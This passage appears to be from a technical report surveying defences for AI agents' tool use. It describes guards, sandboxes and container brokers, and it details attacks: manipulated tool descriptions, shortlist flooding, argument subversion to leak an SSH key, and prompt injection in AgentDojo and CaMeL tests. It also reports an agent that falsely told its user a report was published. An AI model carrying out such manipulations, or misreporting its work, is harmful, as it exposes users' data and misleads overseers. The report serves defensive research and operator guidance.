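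The system has to search its log to check whether an approval has been used. With 50,000 lines in the log, looking up a recent approval took about 164 milliseconds. Reading the log backwards cut this to under a millisecond, though finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds. If the system made a few hundred decisions a day, its log would reach 50,000 lines in a month or two.

The benchmark uncovered four defects in all, none of which the design review had found. The fourth, after the two approval problems and the lost log records, was a programming error that made two kinds of structured record fail every time. The gate treated each failure as a refusal, so the bug made the system look stricter. An operator testing a registry should therefore check that every permitted call runs and that forbidden calls don't.

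### Scoring shell commands

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for letting a model write shell text and then checking it. A checker can interpret a command differently from the shell, so CARE first rewrites each command in a standard form without running it. This stage, called canonicalization, removes wrappers and decodes simple obfuscation.

The second stage, attribution, gives the command four scores between 0 and 1. They measure how risky this type of command is, which files it touches, whether it matches any of 139 known attack patterns, and whether its structure is suspicious. CARE combines them:

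score = 0.3 × command type + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows commands that score below 0.15 and blocks those that score 0.35 or more. The third stage, resolution, handles the commands in between. It immediately blocks those with one strong enough piece of evidence, such as access to a file of passwords, and sends the rest to a language model. For example, a command with a type score of 0.6 and zeros elsewhere scores 0.18 overall, so the model decides.

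The main test used 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. CARE caught 75.91% of the dangerous commands and blocked three (0.91%) of the safe ones. It took 2.32 milliseconds on average, because only 23 of the 549 commands went to the language model. Without the model, CARE caught the same share of dangerous commands, blocked six safe ones and took 0.34 milliseconds.

Liu and colleagues compare CARE with 12 baselines: nine other guards, two versions of CARE and a condition with no guard. A language model that judged every command caught 67.27% of the unsafe commands and blocked 11.25% of the safe ones. Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM, caught more than CARE (82.27%) but blocked 45.90% of the safe commands. Some of the other guards were at a disadvantage, because three are general safety models not designed for shell commands and two are the researchers' own approximations of published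 designs.

False alarms matter more when dangerous commands are rare. If 1% of commands are dangerous, then out of 10,000 commands CARE would block about 76 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 90 safe ones, so more than half of the commands it blocked would be safe.

CARE blocked more of the safe commands in other collections, between 8% and 13%. Some of these safe commands were deliberately difficult because they contained text that looks dangerous but is harmless in context. On a set of published exploits, a simple list of 22 text patterns outperformed CARE on a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms.

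In one test, the language model made CARE less effective. Liu and colleagues collected 600 commands that Qwen3-Coder-30B had written in response to harmful requests, then ran them in a sandbox. With no guard, 74.83% ran successfully. CARE's rules alone reduced this to 37.33%, but adding the language model raised it to 52.50%, because the model approved commands that the rules would have blocked. The same model had written the commands, which may explain why it approved them. On 300 harmless tasks, however, adding the model reduced refusals from seven to one.

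CARE adds very little delay and rarely interferes with ordinary work, so it is a sensible extra layer for an agent that needs a shell. It missed about a quarter of the dangerous commands in the main test, so it doesn't provide confinement. Because it checks each command separately, it also can't detect harm spread over several commands.

### Checking effects instead of text

A registry can fix the `run_tests` command, but the code that the command runs can still do almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a gate that could help, because it checks what a program does rather than the text of the command that started it.

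Tether runs each proposed command in a temporary copy of the filesystem. It records the program's system calls and holds any outgoing network request at a proxy. It then works out a list of simple actions from these records, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and a policy engine checks them. If the policy permits every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards the changes. It also releases or drops each network request by applying the policy to what the program has done so far.

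The engine also tracks where data came from. Suppose an agent uploads a public report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether permits the first upload but blocks the second, because the copy gave the report file a confidential label. A gate that checks only the text of a command would have to treat the two uploads alike.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the engine in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Their policy has 24 rules, and they proved that it maintains seven properties over action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled secret never reaches an outside host. The proofs assume that Tether translates system calls into actions correctly, which the researchers could test but not prove. They generated file operations with known translations and had a model try to defeat the system,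 and both methods helped expose gaps. The attacking model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

The main evaluation replayed recorded sessions in which agents worked on realistic software tasks, some with a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 of the harmful sessions within its scope and interfered with 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. The interference rate was 2.3% on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. Fifty of the 74 interventions came when an agent edited a protected file that its task hadn't mentioned, so a user might have welcomed some of them.

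For comparison, the researchers ran an open version of Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands. It caught 91.6% of the harmful sessions and interfered with 9.7% of the harmless ones. When they also gave it Tether's policy, it caught 89.2% of the harmful sessions and interfered with 3.5% of the harmless ones. It did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts in either setup.

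Tether's perfect score covers only sessions in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether can interpret, which excludes sessions with background processes or database queries. The researchers also refined the policy using sessions from the benchmarks, so it might do worse on unfamiliar tasks. The sessions were recordings, so the agents couldn't respond to being blocked. The tracing slowed the experiments considerably, though faster methods exist.

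### Checking a container before it starts

The environment needs checking too, because a container may not have the settings that the orchestrator requested. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang describe a broker that is the only program allowed to control containers. It works in five steps:

1. It creates a container from a pinned image without starting it.
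2. It inspects the container's actual identity and settings.
3. If these satisfy the policy, it issues a certificate for that container.
4. It inspects the container again.
5. If nothing has changed, it starts the same container.

The second inspection closes a gap similar to the one in Jing's approvals, where something could change between the check and the run.

Zhu and Wang tested the broker with 18 staged cases, nine for each of two agent programs. The two harmless cases ran to completion, and none of the 16 unsafe cases caused an unauthorised start. Six of the unsafe cases failed before the broker created a container. In the other ten, the test removed a permit, changed a setting after the check, or tried to reuse permission from an earlier start.

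Scripts rather than a language model produced the calls, so the experiment tests the broker but not how an agent behaves. Repeating a scripted case should also give the same result, so the 16 refusals are more like items on a checklist than a sample for estimating a failure rate.

The broker controls the request to start a container but relies on the container software to carry it out correctly. An inspection also reads settings without testing whether they work, so it would have missed the unenforced memory limit in AOS-Bench.

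### Combining a guard with a sandbox

Two controls that work separately can still leave a gap when combined. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) gave small software tasks to an agent with a guard, a sandbox or both. In the attack tasks, the project's files contained text meant to make the agent disclose a secret or change a protected file.

The guard checks proposed calls, including whether a web request goes to an approved service, but not the request's contents. The sandbox blocks all network access, so the agent can't upload reports that a user has asked for. When both are in use, a mediator outside the sandbox sends the requests that the guard approves. Singh and Srinivasa ran each task twice in every configuration, first in a pilot and then with a larger set of tasks.

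| Controls | Pilot: harmful attack runs | Pilot: harmless runs completed | Larger set: harmful attack runs | Larger set: harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Both, with mediator and content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

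The sandbox prevented all observed harm but also blocked every upload that users wanted. The mediator allowed those uploads but also let secrets through, because the attacks sent the secrets to an approved service. A check for lines copied from secret files prevented the harm in the pilot. In the larger set, one attack task got past this check on both runs by sending the secret in a slightly different form.

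A follow-up test with two existing products, the guard SafeAgents and the sandbox OpenShell, had a similar outcome. OpenShell alone allowed no harm in 12 attack runs but completed only two of four harmless runs. Combining it with SafeAgents and the mediator completed all four harmless runs, but harm occurred in two of the seven attack runs that the researchers could score.

Twelve of the 80 runs went unscored because a language model that SafeAgents uses as a judge gave no readable verdict. When Singh and Srinivasa repeated the judge's calls, the same 12 failed because the judge reached its 256-token limit before finishing. With a limit of 2,048, it gave a verdict every time. SafeAgents blocks a call when its judge fails, which is the safer response, but an operator who only counted blocked calls could mistake these failures for correct decisions to block.

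The last experiments restricted what the mediator could send. When it accepted only four exact messages, it blocked both attack runs but also both harmless ones, because the agent had written a line break in the wrong form. After every refusal, the agent told the user that it had published the report. A revised rule that accepted equivalent forms let both harmless uploads through and still blocked the attacks. The result is encouraging, but it rests on a single pair of tasks and one approved message.

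A registry would avoid the formatting problem. The model could choose an action called `report_status` with the label `ok`, and the orchestrator would write the whole message. This wouldn't work for reports that the model has to compose, so the operator would still need a rule about their content.

All these counts come from one local model and attacks that didn't adapt to the defences. They are too small to estimate how often such failures happen, but they show that approving a destination isn't enough when the model writes the message.

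### Whether the permitted action was the right one

A gate can pass tests like these and still run an action that nobody wanted. Jing's cases start with an action the agent has already proposed, and the correct verdict depends on the action and its approval, not on what the user asked for. Zhu and Wang's tests leave out the model. A test of the example registry's gate would count allowing `publish_release` for a release manager as correct, even if a planted line of text had prompted the call.

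Examining effects helps only partly, because an agent that adds a harmful change to a file it is supposed to edit may not break any rule about files or networks. Sistla and colleagues' perfect score doesn't cover sessions that can't be judged without examining the content of the agent's work, which they report are 28.2% of the sessions in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other.

To test whether a model chooses correctly among the permitted actions, researchers have to know what the user wanted and run a real model.

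## Experiments that change tool names and descriptions

Researchers can test how tool metadata affects a model's choice by changing only the metadata and keeping the user's request fixed. If the model then picks a different tool, the wording made the difference. Most researchers who have tried this were studying open marketplaces, where suppliers describe their own tools and compete for use. Suppliers don't control the wording when an operator writes every registry entry, but the model still chooses by reading text.

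### How a model chooses from metadata

The model can't inspect the code behind a tool, so it has to rely on the tool metadata in its input. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, describe an attacker who looks for the name and description that maximise

Σ_q P(model calls tool t | system prompt, all tool definitions, request q)

The sum covers a set of typical requests. The probability depends on all the definitions together, so rewriting one description can also change how often the model picks the other tools.

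A catalogue with thousands of tools won't fit in the model's input, so a program called a retriever first makes a shortlist. It converts the request and each tool's metadata into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares them, often by cosine similarity:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The retriever passes the k most similar tools to the model, and k is often as small as five. The model can choose only from this shortlist.

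An attacker needs write access to some of the metadata to exploit either step. A free account may be enough in an open catalogue, while in a closed registry the attacker must be able to edit the registry itself or something that feeds text into it.

Altered metadata can lead to three outcomes. The model may choose a tool that the attacker runs, which gives the attacker any data in the call and control over the result. It may choose the wrong one of the operator's own trusted tools. Or it may choose the right tool but fill in an argument the user didn't want. Most of the experiments measure how often a model chooses the attacker's tool, but an operator with a closed registry mainly has to worry about the other two outcomes.

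### Competition between similar tools

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models a request and two tools that did exactly the same thing. One tool had its original description and the other had an edited one. The main experiment used 258 requests, each with the tools in both orders. When the researchers combined several edits, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the figures were 69.6% and 6.2%.

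The order of the tools also had a large effect. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B used the first in 76.7% and never used the second. Averaged over both orders, GPT-4.1 would therefore use an unedited tool in about 47% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in about 38%. The edits raised use from those baselines by about 29 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 31 for Qwen2.5-7B. The ratios make the effect look larger because the edits also eliminated most use of the other tool.

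The most effective single edit was adding a sentence that said the tool was effective and should have priority, which produced a ratio of more than 7 to 1 with both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. Claiming that the tool was actively maintained produced a ratio of 4.3 to 1 with GPT-4.1 but only 1.8 to 1 with Qwen2.5-7B. Mentioning a well-known company helped somewhat with GPT-4.1 and hardly at all with Qwen2.5-7B, and changing the tone made little difference with either model.

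Faghih and colleagues then compared edits on ten models. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was the most sensitive to assertive wording, using the assertively described tool in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. They suggest that reasoning might amplify such preferences, but one model is little evidence for that. These choices did no harm, since both tools worked equally well, and GPT-4.1 made a correct call in about 80% of cases whichever tool it preferred.

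In *ToolTweak*, Sneh and colleagues tested more realistic competition. They used ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, with five real services for each and 100 requests per task. Their choice of tasks followed *BiasBusters*, another 2025 study of bias in tool selection. The attacker is a supplier who can rewrite a tool's name and description but not its argument schema, and who can see the competing tools, a sample of requests and statistics on how often agents choose each tool. Another language model proposes new wording over ten rounds, and the attacker keeps the version that agents choose most often. The researchers shuffled the order of the tools to control for position.

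They compared this attack with a simpler one that adds a few fixed promotional sentences, based on edits Faghih and colleagues had tested. They also tried a defence in which the agent's own model rewrites every description in neutral language before choosing a tool. The table shows how often each model picked the attacker's tool.

| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | Fixed sentences | ToolTweak, descriptions rewritten | Fixed sentences, descriptions rewritten |
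|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 48.6% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% | 30.1% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% | 63.3% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% | 32.7% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% | 27.2% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 32.7% |

The fixed sentences did better than ToolTweak's ten rounds of optimisation on five of the six models, so an attacker doesn't need much skill. The ToolTweak figures may be slightly too high, because each one is the best of ten rounds scored on the same 100 requests.

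Rewriting the descriptions brought the selection rate for tools with the fixed sentences close to the 20% baseline on three models, but was less effective against ToolTweak. One likely reason is that ToolTweak also changes tool names, which the defence left alone. An attacker who optimised against the defence regained some of the lost selection rate, reaching 59.7% on DeepSeek Chat.

*Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest success rates of the 2025 experiments, but its rates measure something different from the others. The researchers simulated agents in ten fields, including IT operations and portfolio management. The attacker publishes a tool in a marketplace and can write its name, description and argument schema, but can't see the agent's system prompt. The tool competes with the agent's usual ones, such as a portfolio manager in finance. When the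 attacker knew the agent's field and tools, the attack success rate ranged from 81% for GPT-4o-mini to 96% for Gemma-3 27B, with Llama-3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B at about 95%. Without that knowledge, it ranged from 23% to 83%.

These agents make several calls per task, and the success rate measures whether they called the attacker's tool at all. Most of them also finished the task, so they often seem to have called the attacker's tool in addition to the usual tools, not in place of them. Mo and colleagues also tried model-written metadata without repeated optimisation. It succeeded 72% to 90% of the time in the targeted setting, so optimisation added only 4 to 12 percentage points.

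Each agent held an invented user profile with 11 personal details and an instruction not to disclose them. The attacker's tool listed such details as arguments in its schema, and the agents supplied nearly all of them, with credit card numbers the main exception. A system prompt instructing the agent to reject suspicious tools lowered the targeted success rate by less than 7 points on every model.

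### Taking over the shortlist

When a retriever shortlists tools for a model, an attacker can try to influence both the shortlist and the model's final choice. ToolHijacker, another attack from 2025, targets both for a particular task, usually with a tool description that contains injected instructions. The attacker refines the text on a substitute retriever and model. According to *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026), the attack can become less effective when the substitutes differ too much from the real retriever and model.

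*ToolFlood* focuses on the shortlist. If an attacker publishes k tools whose metadata is closer to the request than any legitimate tool's, the retriever fills the whole shortlist with the attacker's tools. Even a model that is fully resistant to persuasive wording then has no legitimate tool to choose.

Jawad and Brunel tested this on a catalogue of 11,759 tools, from which a retriever shortlisted five for each request. Their attacker couldn't see the retriever or the legitimate tools but had a sample of likely user requests. For each of ten tasks, the attacker used 100 requests to write the fake tools, and the researchers tested them on 50 others. An average of 145 fake tools, about 1.2% of the catalogue, filled the entire shortlist for 91% of requests. GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini then picked a fake tool 95% to 96% of the time. When the researchers added 200 fake tools that weren't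 aimed at particular requests, the models picked one at most 1% of the time.

Filters that look for injected instructions made no difference, because the fake descriptions didn't contain any. The best of six defences allowed each publisher only two places on the shortlist. In a test with 100 fake tools, this reduced how often GPT-4o chose a fake tool from 84.8% to 41.4%. An attacker with several accounts could get around the limit.

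The study excludes vetted company catalogues. A short registry like the four-action example doesn't need a retriever, and a longer one won't be flooded if the operator writes every entry. But a retriever can still leave the right action off the shortlist when the action's description is worded differently from the request, and the model then has to choose a wrong action or none.

### Skills and reusable prompts

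A skill is a packaged capability with a description that the model reads, much like a tool. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, tested whether wording could steer a model's choice of skill without obvious promotion. Their attacker publishes a skill, which the user installs, and a reusable prompt of the kind people copy from prompt markets. The skill and the prompt share details that make the skill look like a good match for the request.

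Each model chose from seven skills in the same field, so an even split would give the attacker's skill 14.3% of selections. On average, the eight models chose it 15.2% of the time without the attack and 63.5% with it, but the attacker had to control part of the user's request as well as the description. When the researchers changed only the description, the rate rose from 15.4% to 27.4%, and this gain of 12 percentage points better indicates the effect of metadata alone.

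Newer models weren't generally more resistant. Averaged over the four fields, the full attack raised the rate at which GPT-5.1 selected the target by about 66 percentage points, compared with about 12 for Llama-2-7B, a much older model. A model that is better at matching requests to descriptions may also respond more strongly to a description that an attacker wrote to match the request.

Seven technically experienced reviewers each examined ten pairs of prompts and descriptions without knowing which were attacks. They blocked the subtle attack in 2 of 70 judgements (2.9%), compared with 91.4% for a version that openly told the model which skill to use. Five language models acting as inspectors let the subtle attack through 82.9% of the time on average. Two automated filters blocked it more often, but also blocked 26.5% and 37.5% of harmless inputs.

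### The right tool with altered arguments

Models also use a tool's description to decide how to fill in the tool's arguments. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of a project report. The agent correctly chooses a file-reading tool, but an altered description makes it open the user's private SSH key instead of the report, even though the tool's code and argument schema haven't changed.

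The GRAFT attack makes small changes to a tool's description, near the words that relate to the target argument. It tests the new description on invented requests, then revises it in response to the agent's mistakes. The attacker needs to control the tool's description but doesn't see the real requests. An attempt succeeds only if the agent calls the intended tool with the exact value the attacker wants. The baseline success rate is probably low, because an agent asked for a report would hardly ever open a private key by chance.

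Dai and colleagues measured how often an attack both succeeded and evaded five detectors. Across six models, the rate averaged 93.8% on a benchmark of 16 tasks, 81.5% on another of 18 and 63.8% on a third of 75. They attribute the third benchmark's lower rate partly to its requests, which state the value the user wants. But with Qwen3.8-27B and no detectors, the attack still succeeded on 88% of those 75 tasks.

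The paper also reports that limiting the length of descriptions cut the success rate of an earlier attack, CTH, from 81.2% to 31%. CTH uses an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, and one version writes descriptions averaging 805 tokens. The two percentages appear to measure different things. In the paper's detailed results for Qwen3.8-27B, 81.2% is the success rate without detectors, while 31% counts only successes that the detectors missed. Without the length limit, CTH succeeded undetected on 68.8% of tasks, so the comparable drop is from 11 of the benchmark's 16 tasks to 5.

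The effect of the length limit also varied between models. The attack's average success rate across all eight fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, but on GPT-5.6-Luna it rose from 68.8% to 88%. A length limit is easy to add and probably worth having, but it won't stop GRAFT, whose descriptions average only 70 tokens.

Several runtime defences use a model to judge from a tool's description whether a call looks legitimate. GRAFT defeats this check by describing the harmful value as normal in the tool's description. Against Qwen3.8-27B with four kinds of defence running together, the attack still succeeded on 81.2%, 66.7% and 50.7% of tasks in the three benchmarks. In a separate test, training the same model on examples of the attack reduced the attack's success rate from 84.4% to 37.8%, but the model's accuracy in choosing tools for ordinary requests fell from 93.3% to 78.0%.

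GRAFT's high success rates depend on its search methods. When the researchers removed them and had a model simply rewrite the description, success fell from 88% and 100% on two benchmarks to between 12% and 17%.

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, all tested by Dai and colleagues. None of the six studies has a Claude model or GPT-6 Astra among its targets, and the only Gemini target is 2.5 Flash Lite, from 2025. The 2025 percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models, but the 2026 results make it unlikely that the problem disappeared with newer models.

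### From open marketplaces to a closed registry

In a closed registry, no supplier can add a competing tool or advertise an existing one. An outsider would have to compromise the registry to change a description. That access may also let them change the commands, which would destroy confinement and make persuasive wording unnecessary. Protecting write access to the registry therefore takes priority over defending against persuasive descriptions.

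However, a tool's description can be easier to change than its command, because some software generates descriptions from comments in a project's code. An agent that can edit those comments, or an outsider who can contribute to them, can influence the model's choice of tool without changing the registry. The operator can prevent this by storing each description with its command in the same protected entry.

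Adding even one outside tool again lets text the operator didn't write influence which tools the model chooses. The tool's description goes into the same input as the operator's own descriptions, and Sneh and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one tool's description can change how an agent uses other tools. The description of an outside weather service could therefore affect whether the model chooses `run_tests` or `publish_release`.

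Wording still biases tool choice when every description is honest. In the skill-selection study, without any manipulation, GPT-5.1 chose the target skills in 21.7% of the data-analysis cases and 0.5% of the document-processing cases, although an even split would be 14.3%. Some of that difference may reflect how well the skills suited the requests. That can't explain the order effects that Faghih and colleagues found, because their tools were identical.

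It is much less clear how often this bias would make a model choose the wrong trusted action. The tools in most of these experiments were close substitutes, so the request gave the model little reason to prefer one. The four actions in the example registry do different things, and a request to run the billing tests leaves little doubt about which one to use. The risk is greater with a request like "get the beta ready", which could mean running the tests, building the documentation or publishing. A slightly more inviting description of `publish_release` might then lead the model to publish, a far more serious mistake than picking the wrong weather service.

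### What an operator can do about wording

Operators can remove the supplier's influence on tool descriptions by writing them in-house, even for outside tools. This is safer than having a model paraphrase the supplier's text, since a paraphrase may preserve a misleading claim about what the tool does.

In-house descriptions should have the same form and roughly the same length throughout the registry. Faghih and colleagues found that adding a usage example made Qwen2.5-7B choose a tool 1.6 times as often as an identical one without an example. If an operator adds an example to one entry, it makes sense to add one to the others. The effects differed between models, so descriptions balanced for one model may not be balanced for its replacement.

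Neutral names help for the same reason. Sneh and colleagues found that two identical tools were selected at very different rates when one name ended in "1" and the other in "2", perhaps because the numbers look like a ranking. It is therefore better to avoid names such as `run_tests_1` or `best_tests`. But a name can't be completely neutral, because the model has to learn something from it. A name like `action_a` would remove the bias from the name but make the model rely more on the description.

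Randomising the order of actions prevents one from always benefiting from its position, but it doesn't make any single choice more accurate. If a model always picks the first of two plausible actions, it will be wrong either every time or never under a fixed order, and half the time under a shuffled one. When the wrong action is harmful, shuffling may be worse than a fixed order that happens to put the right one first.

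Random order is more useful in testing. Four actions have 4! = 24 possible orders, so an operator could try 50 requests in every order with 1,200 calls. If the model's answer to a request changes with the order, the request is ambiguous to the model, and the operator can rewrite the descriptions or require confirmation for that request. The operator can then run the same requests with differently worded descriptions and compare how often the model chooses each action, which directly measures how much the wording steers it.

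Reviewing the metadata catches open attempts to direct the model, but the skill-selection study suggests that people miss subtle ones. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the DataSentinel detector flagged at least 85% of harmless tool descriptions, possibly because ordinary descriptions are written as instructions. A reviewer can also run the behavioural test above, which shows whether a change in wording alters the model's choices even if the text looks harmless.

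Hashing ensures that the model reads the text the reviewer approved. The orchestrator can compute

metadata digest = SHA-256(name, description, argument schema)

for each entry, with the fields in a fixed format, and refuse to load an entry whose digest doesn't match the approved one. This detects a supplier who changes a description after approval. The approved digests have to be stored somewhere the registry's editors can't change alone, because otherwise an attacker could replace the text and the digest together. Separate digests for each entry also allow the orchestrator to shuffle the list without causing a mismatch.

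As with a pinned image, a matching digest doesn't show that the approved content was sound. If a marketplace tool's description is poisoned from the start, as in most of these experiments, it will still pass the hash check.

Fixed arguments offer the most dependable protection against the attack in *Subverting Tool Arguments*. Because `run_tests` accepts only six suite names, no description can make the model pass it the path of a private key. An altered description could still make the model choose `stable` instead of `beta` for `publish_release`, because both are on the list. For such choices, the orchestrator can require the user to supply the value through a form or a confirmation, so that the model doesn't fill it in.

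## Experiments that plant instructions in the data an agent reads

Even when an operator writes every tool description, the agent usually still reads text written by other people, because most useful work involves emails, documents or logs. To study the risk this creates, researchers give an agent a trusted request and a fixed set of legitimate tools, then hide an instruction in something the agent will read. If the agent obeys the instruction, selection integrity has failed, even though every tool is genuine.

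### AgentDojo

Most of this research uses a test bed that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team chat, a bank and a travel agency, with about 70 tools and 97 user tasks. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill described in a file. Each setting also has a list of attacker goals, such as sending the user's money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every goal in the same setting gives

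40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases.

In each case, the attacker's text appears in data that the agent needs for the user's task. Ordinary software examines the agent's answer and the state of the simulated inbox or bank account to decide whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

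AgentDojo has three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's whole goal.

The attack success rate includes any cases where the agent would have taken the action without the planted instruction. This probably matters little here, because an agent counting appointments has no reason to email someone a security code unless it reads an instruction to do so.

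The main attack tested in 2024 was a message that claimed to come from the user and asked the agent to do something else first. GPT-4o obeyed it in 47.7% of cases. Three simpler wordings succeeded in 3.7% to 5.7% of cases. Addressing the model by the wrong name roughly halved the main attack's success rate. Some weak models looked safe because they weren't capable of completing the attacker's task.

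In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues repeated the test on newer models. They divided each setting's tools among two to four helper agents under a lead agent, which did not change the average difficulty of the user tasks.

| Model | Year of test | User tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 78.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 69.0% | 47.7% |
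| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 66.6% | 11.3% |
| Command R+ | 2024 | 25.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2026 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2026 | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2026 | 27.8% | 2.1% |

The attack success rates from the two years aren't directly comparable because the mix of test cases changed. The current version of AgentDojo has 949 cases, which *SecOPD* (2026) breaks down by setting. All 320 new cases are in the workspace setting, raising its share of the total from 38% to 59%. Workspace attacks may be harder to carry out. In *IterInject* (2026), which studied automatically improved injections, they succeeded 11.1% of the time on average, compared with 53.7% in the banking setting. The overall rate could therefore have fallen even if models had not improved. But the 2026 results for GPT-4.1 and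 GPT-5.5 on the same test differ greatly.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent rarely acts. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the usual system prompt, but the model often put off financial actions when the request lacked details. The researchers therefore switched to a prompt telling it that it had enough information to proceed.

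They also compared two definitions of success. AgentDojo counts an attack only if the agent completes the goal with the right arguments, while a relaxed definition also counts failed attempts. The relaxed definition is closer to selection integrity, because an attacker who gets an agent to call the wrong tool has steered its choice even if the call fails. One AgentDojo goal is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both.

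### Choosing the tools before reading the data

AgentDojo includes a simple defence called the tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model picks the tools that the user's request seems to need, and the software removes the others. This gives each task its own short allowlist.

The filter reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 7.5%. It works well when the user's task only involves reading and the attacker needs to send or change something. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack. If all the remaining successes came from those cases, the attack worked in about 44% of them (7.5 ÷ 17), close to the rate without a defence. The filter would then have removed tools without making the model any better at choosing among those that remained.

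Debenedetti and colleagues identify two other weaknesses in the filter. Like a fixed plan, it fails when the result of one call determines what to do next. If a user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, an attacker can also inject an instruction to wait until a later task makes the tool required for the attack available.

In 2026, *IterInject* reported that the filter also cut the attack success rate on a DeepSeek model, from 32.9% with no defence to 0.4%. Repeating the user's request after each tool call cut it to 12.7%. The paper gives the same 32.9% for AgentDojo's standard attack, so the 0.4% may not show how well the filter blocks optimised injections.

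### CaMeL

CaMeL, Google DeepMind's version of the dual-LLM pattern, fixes the calls as well as the tools. Willison (2025) explains the method in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. A privileged model might write this program:

```python
message = latest_email()
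address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, subject="Reminder", body="We meet tomorrow at ten.")
```

The system then works as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before anyone opens the email.
2. A special interpreter runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the email and tags it with its source and the people allowed to read it.
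3. The quarantined model extracts the address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address gets the same tags.
5. Before `send_email` runs, a policy checks the tags. It can allow a known recipient and ask the user about an unknown one.

As in plan-then-execute, the first step protects the choice of action. The later steps protect only the arguments that a policy covers. A similar program in *The LLMbda Calculus* has a policy that requires a trusted subject and body but doesn't check the recipient, so text in the email can still determine who receives the message.

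CaMeL's developers claim that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%, but cites a different paper for that figure.

In more recent tests, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave every agent its own copy of CaMeL and set no data policies, so the tests mainly measure the effect of fixing the program in advance. The attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was zero for the other three models.

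CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format before the agents could do reasonably well.

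Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL passed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants on Slack. An instruction in the database told the agent to also email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the lead agent both treated the text as data, but the lead agent then pasted its summary into a message to the notification agent. That agent read the message as a request from its user and wrote a program that also sent the email.

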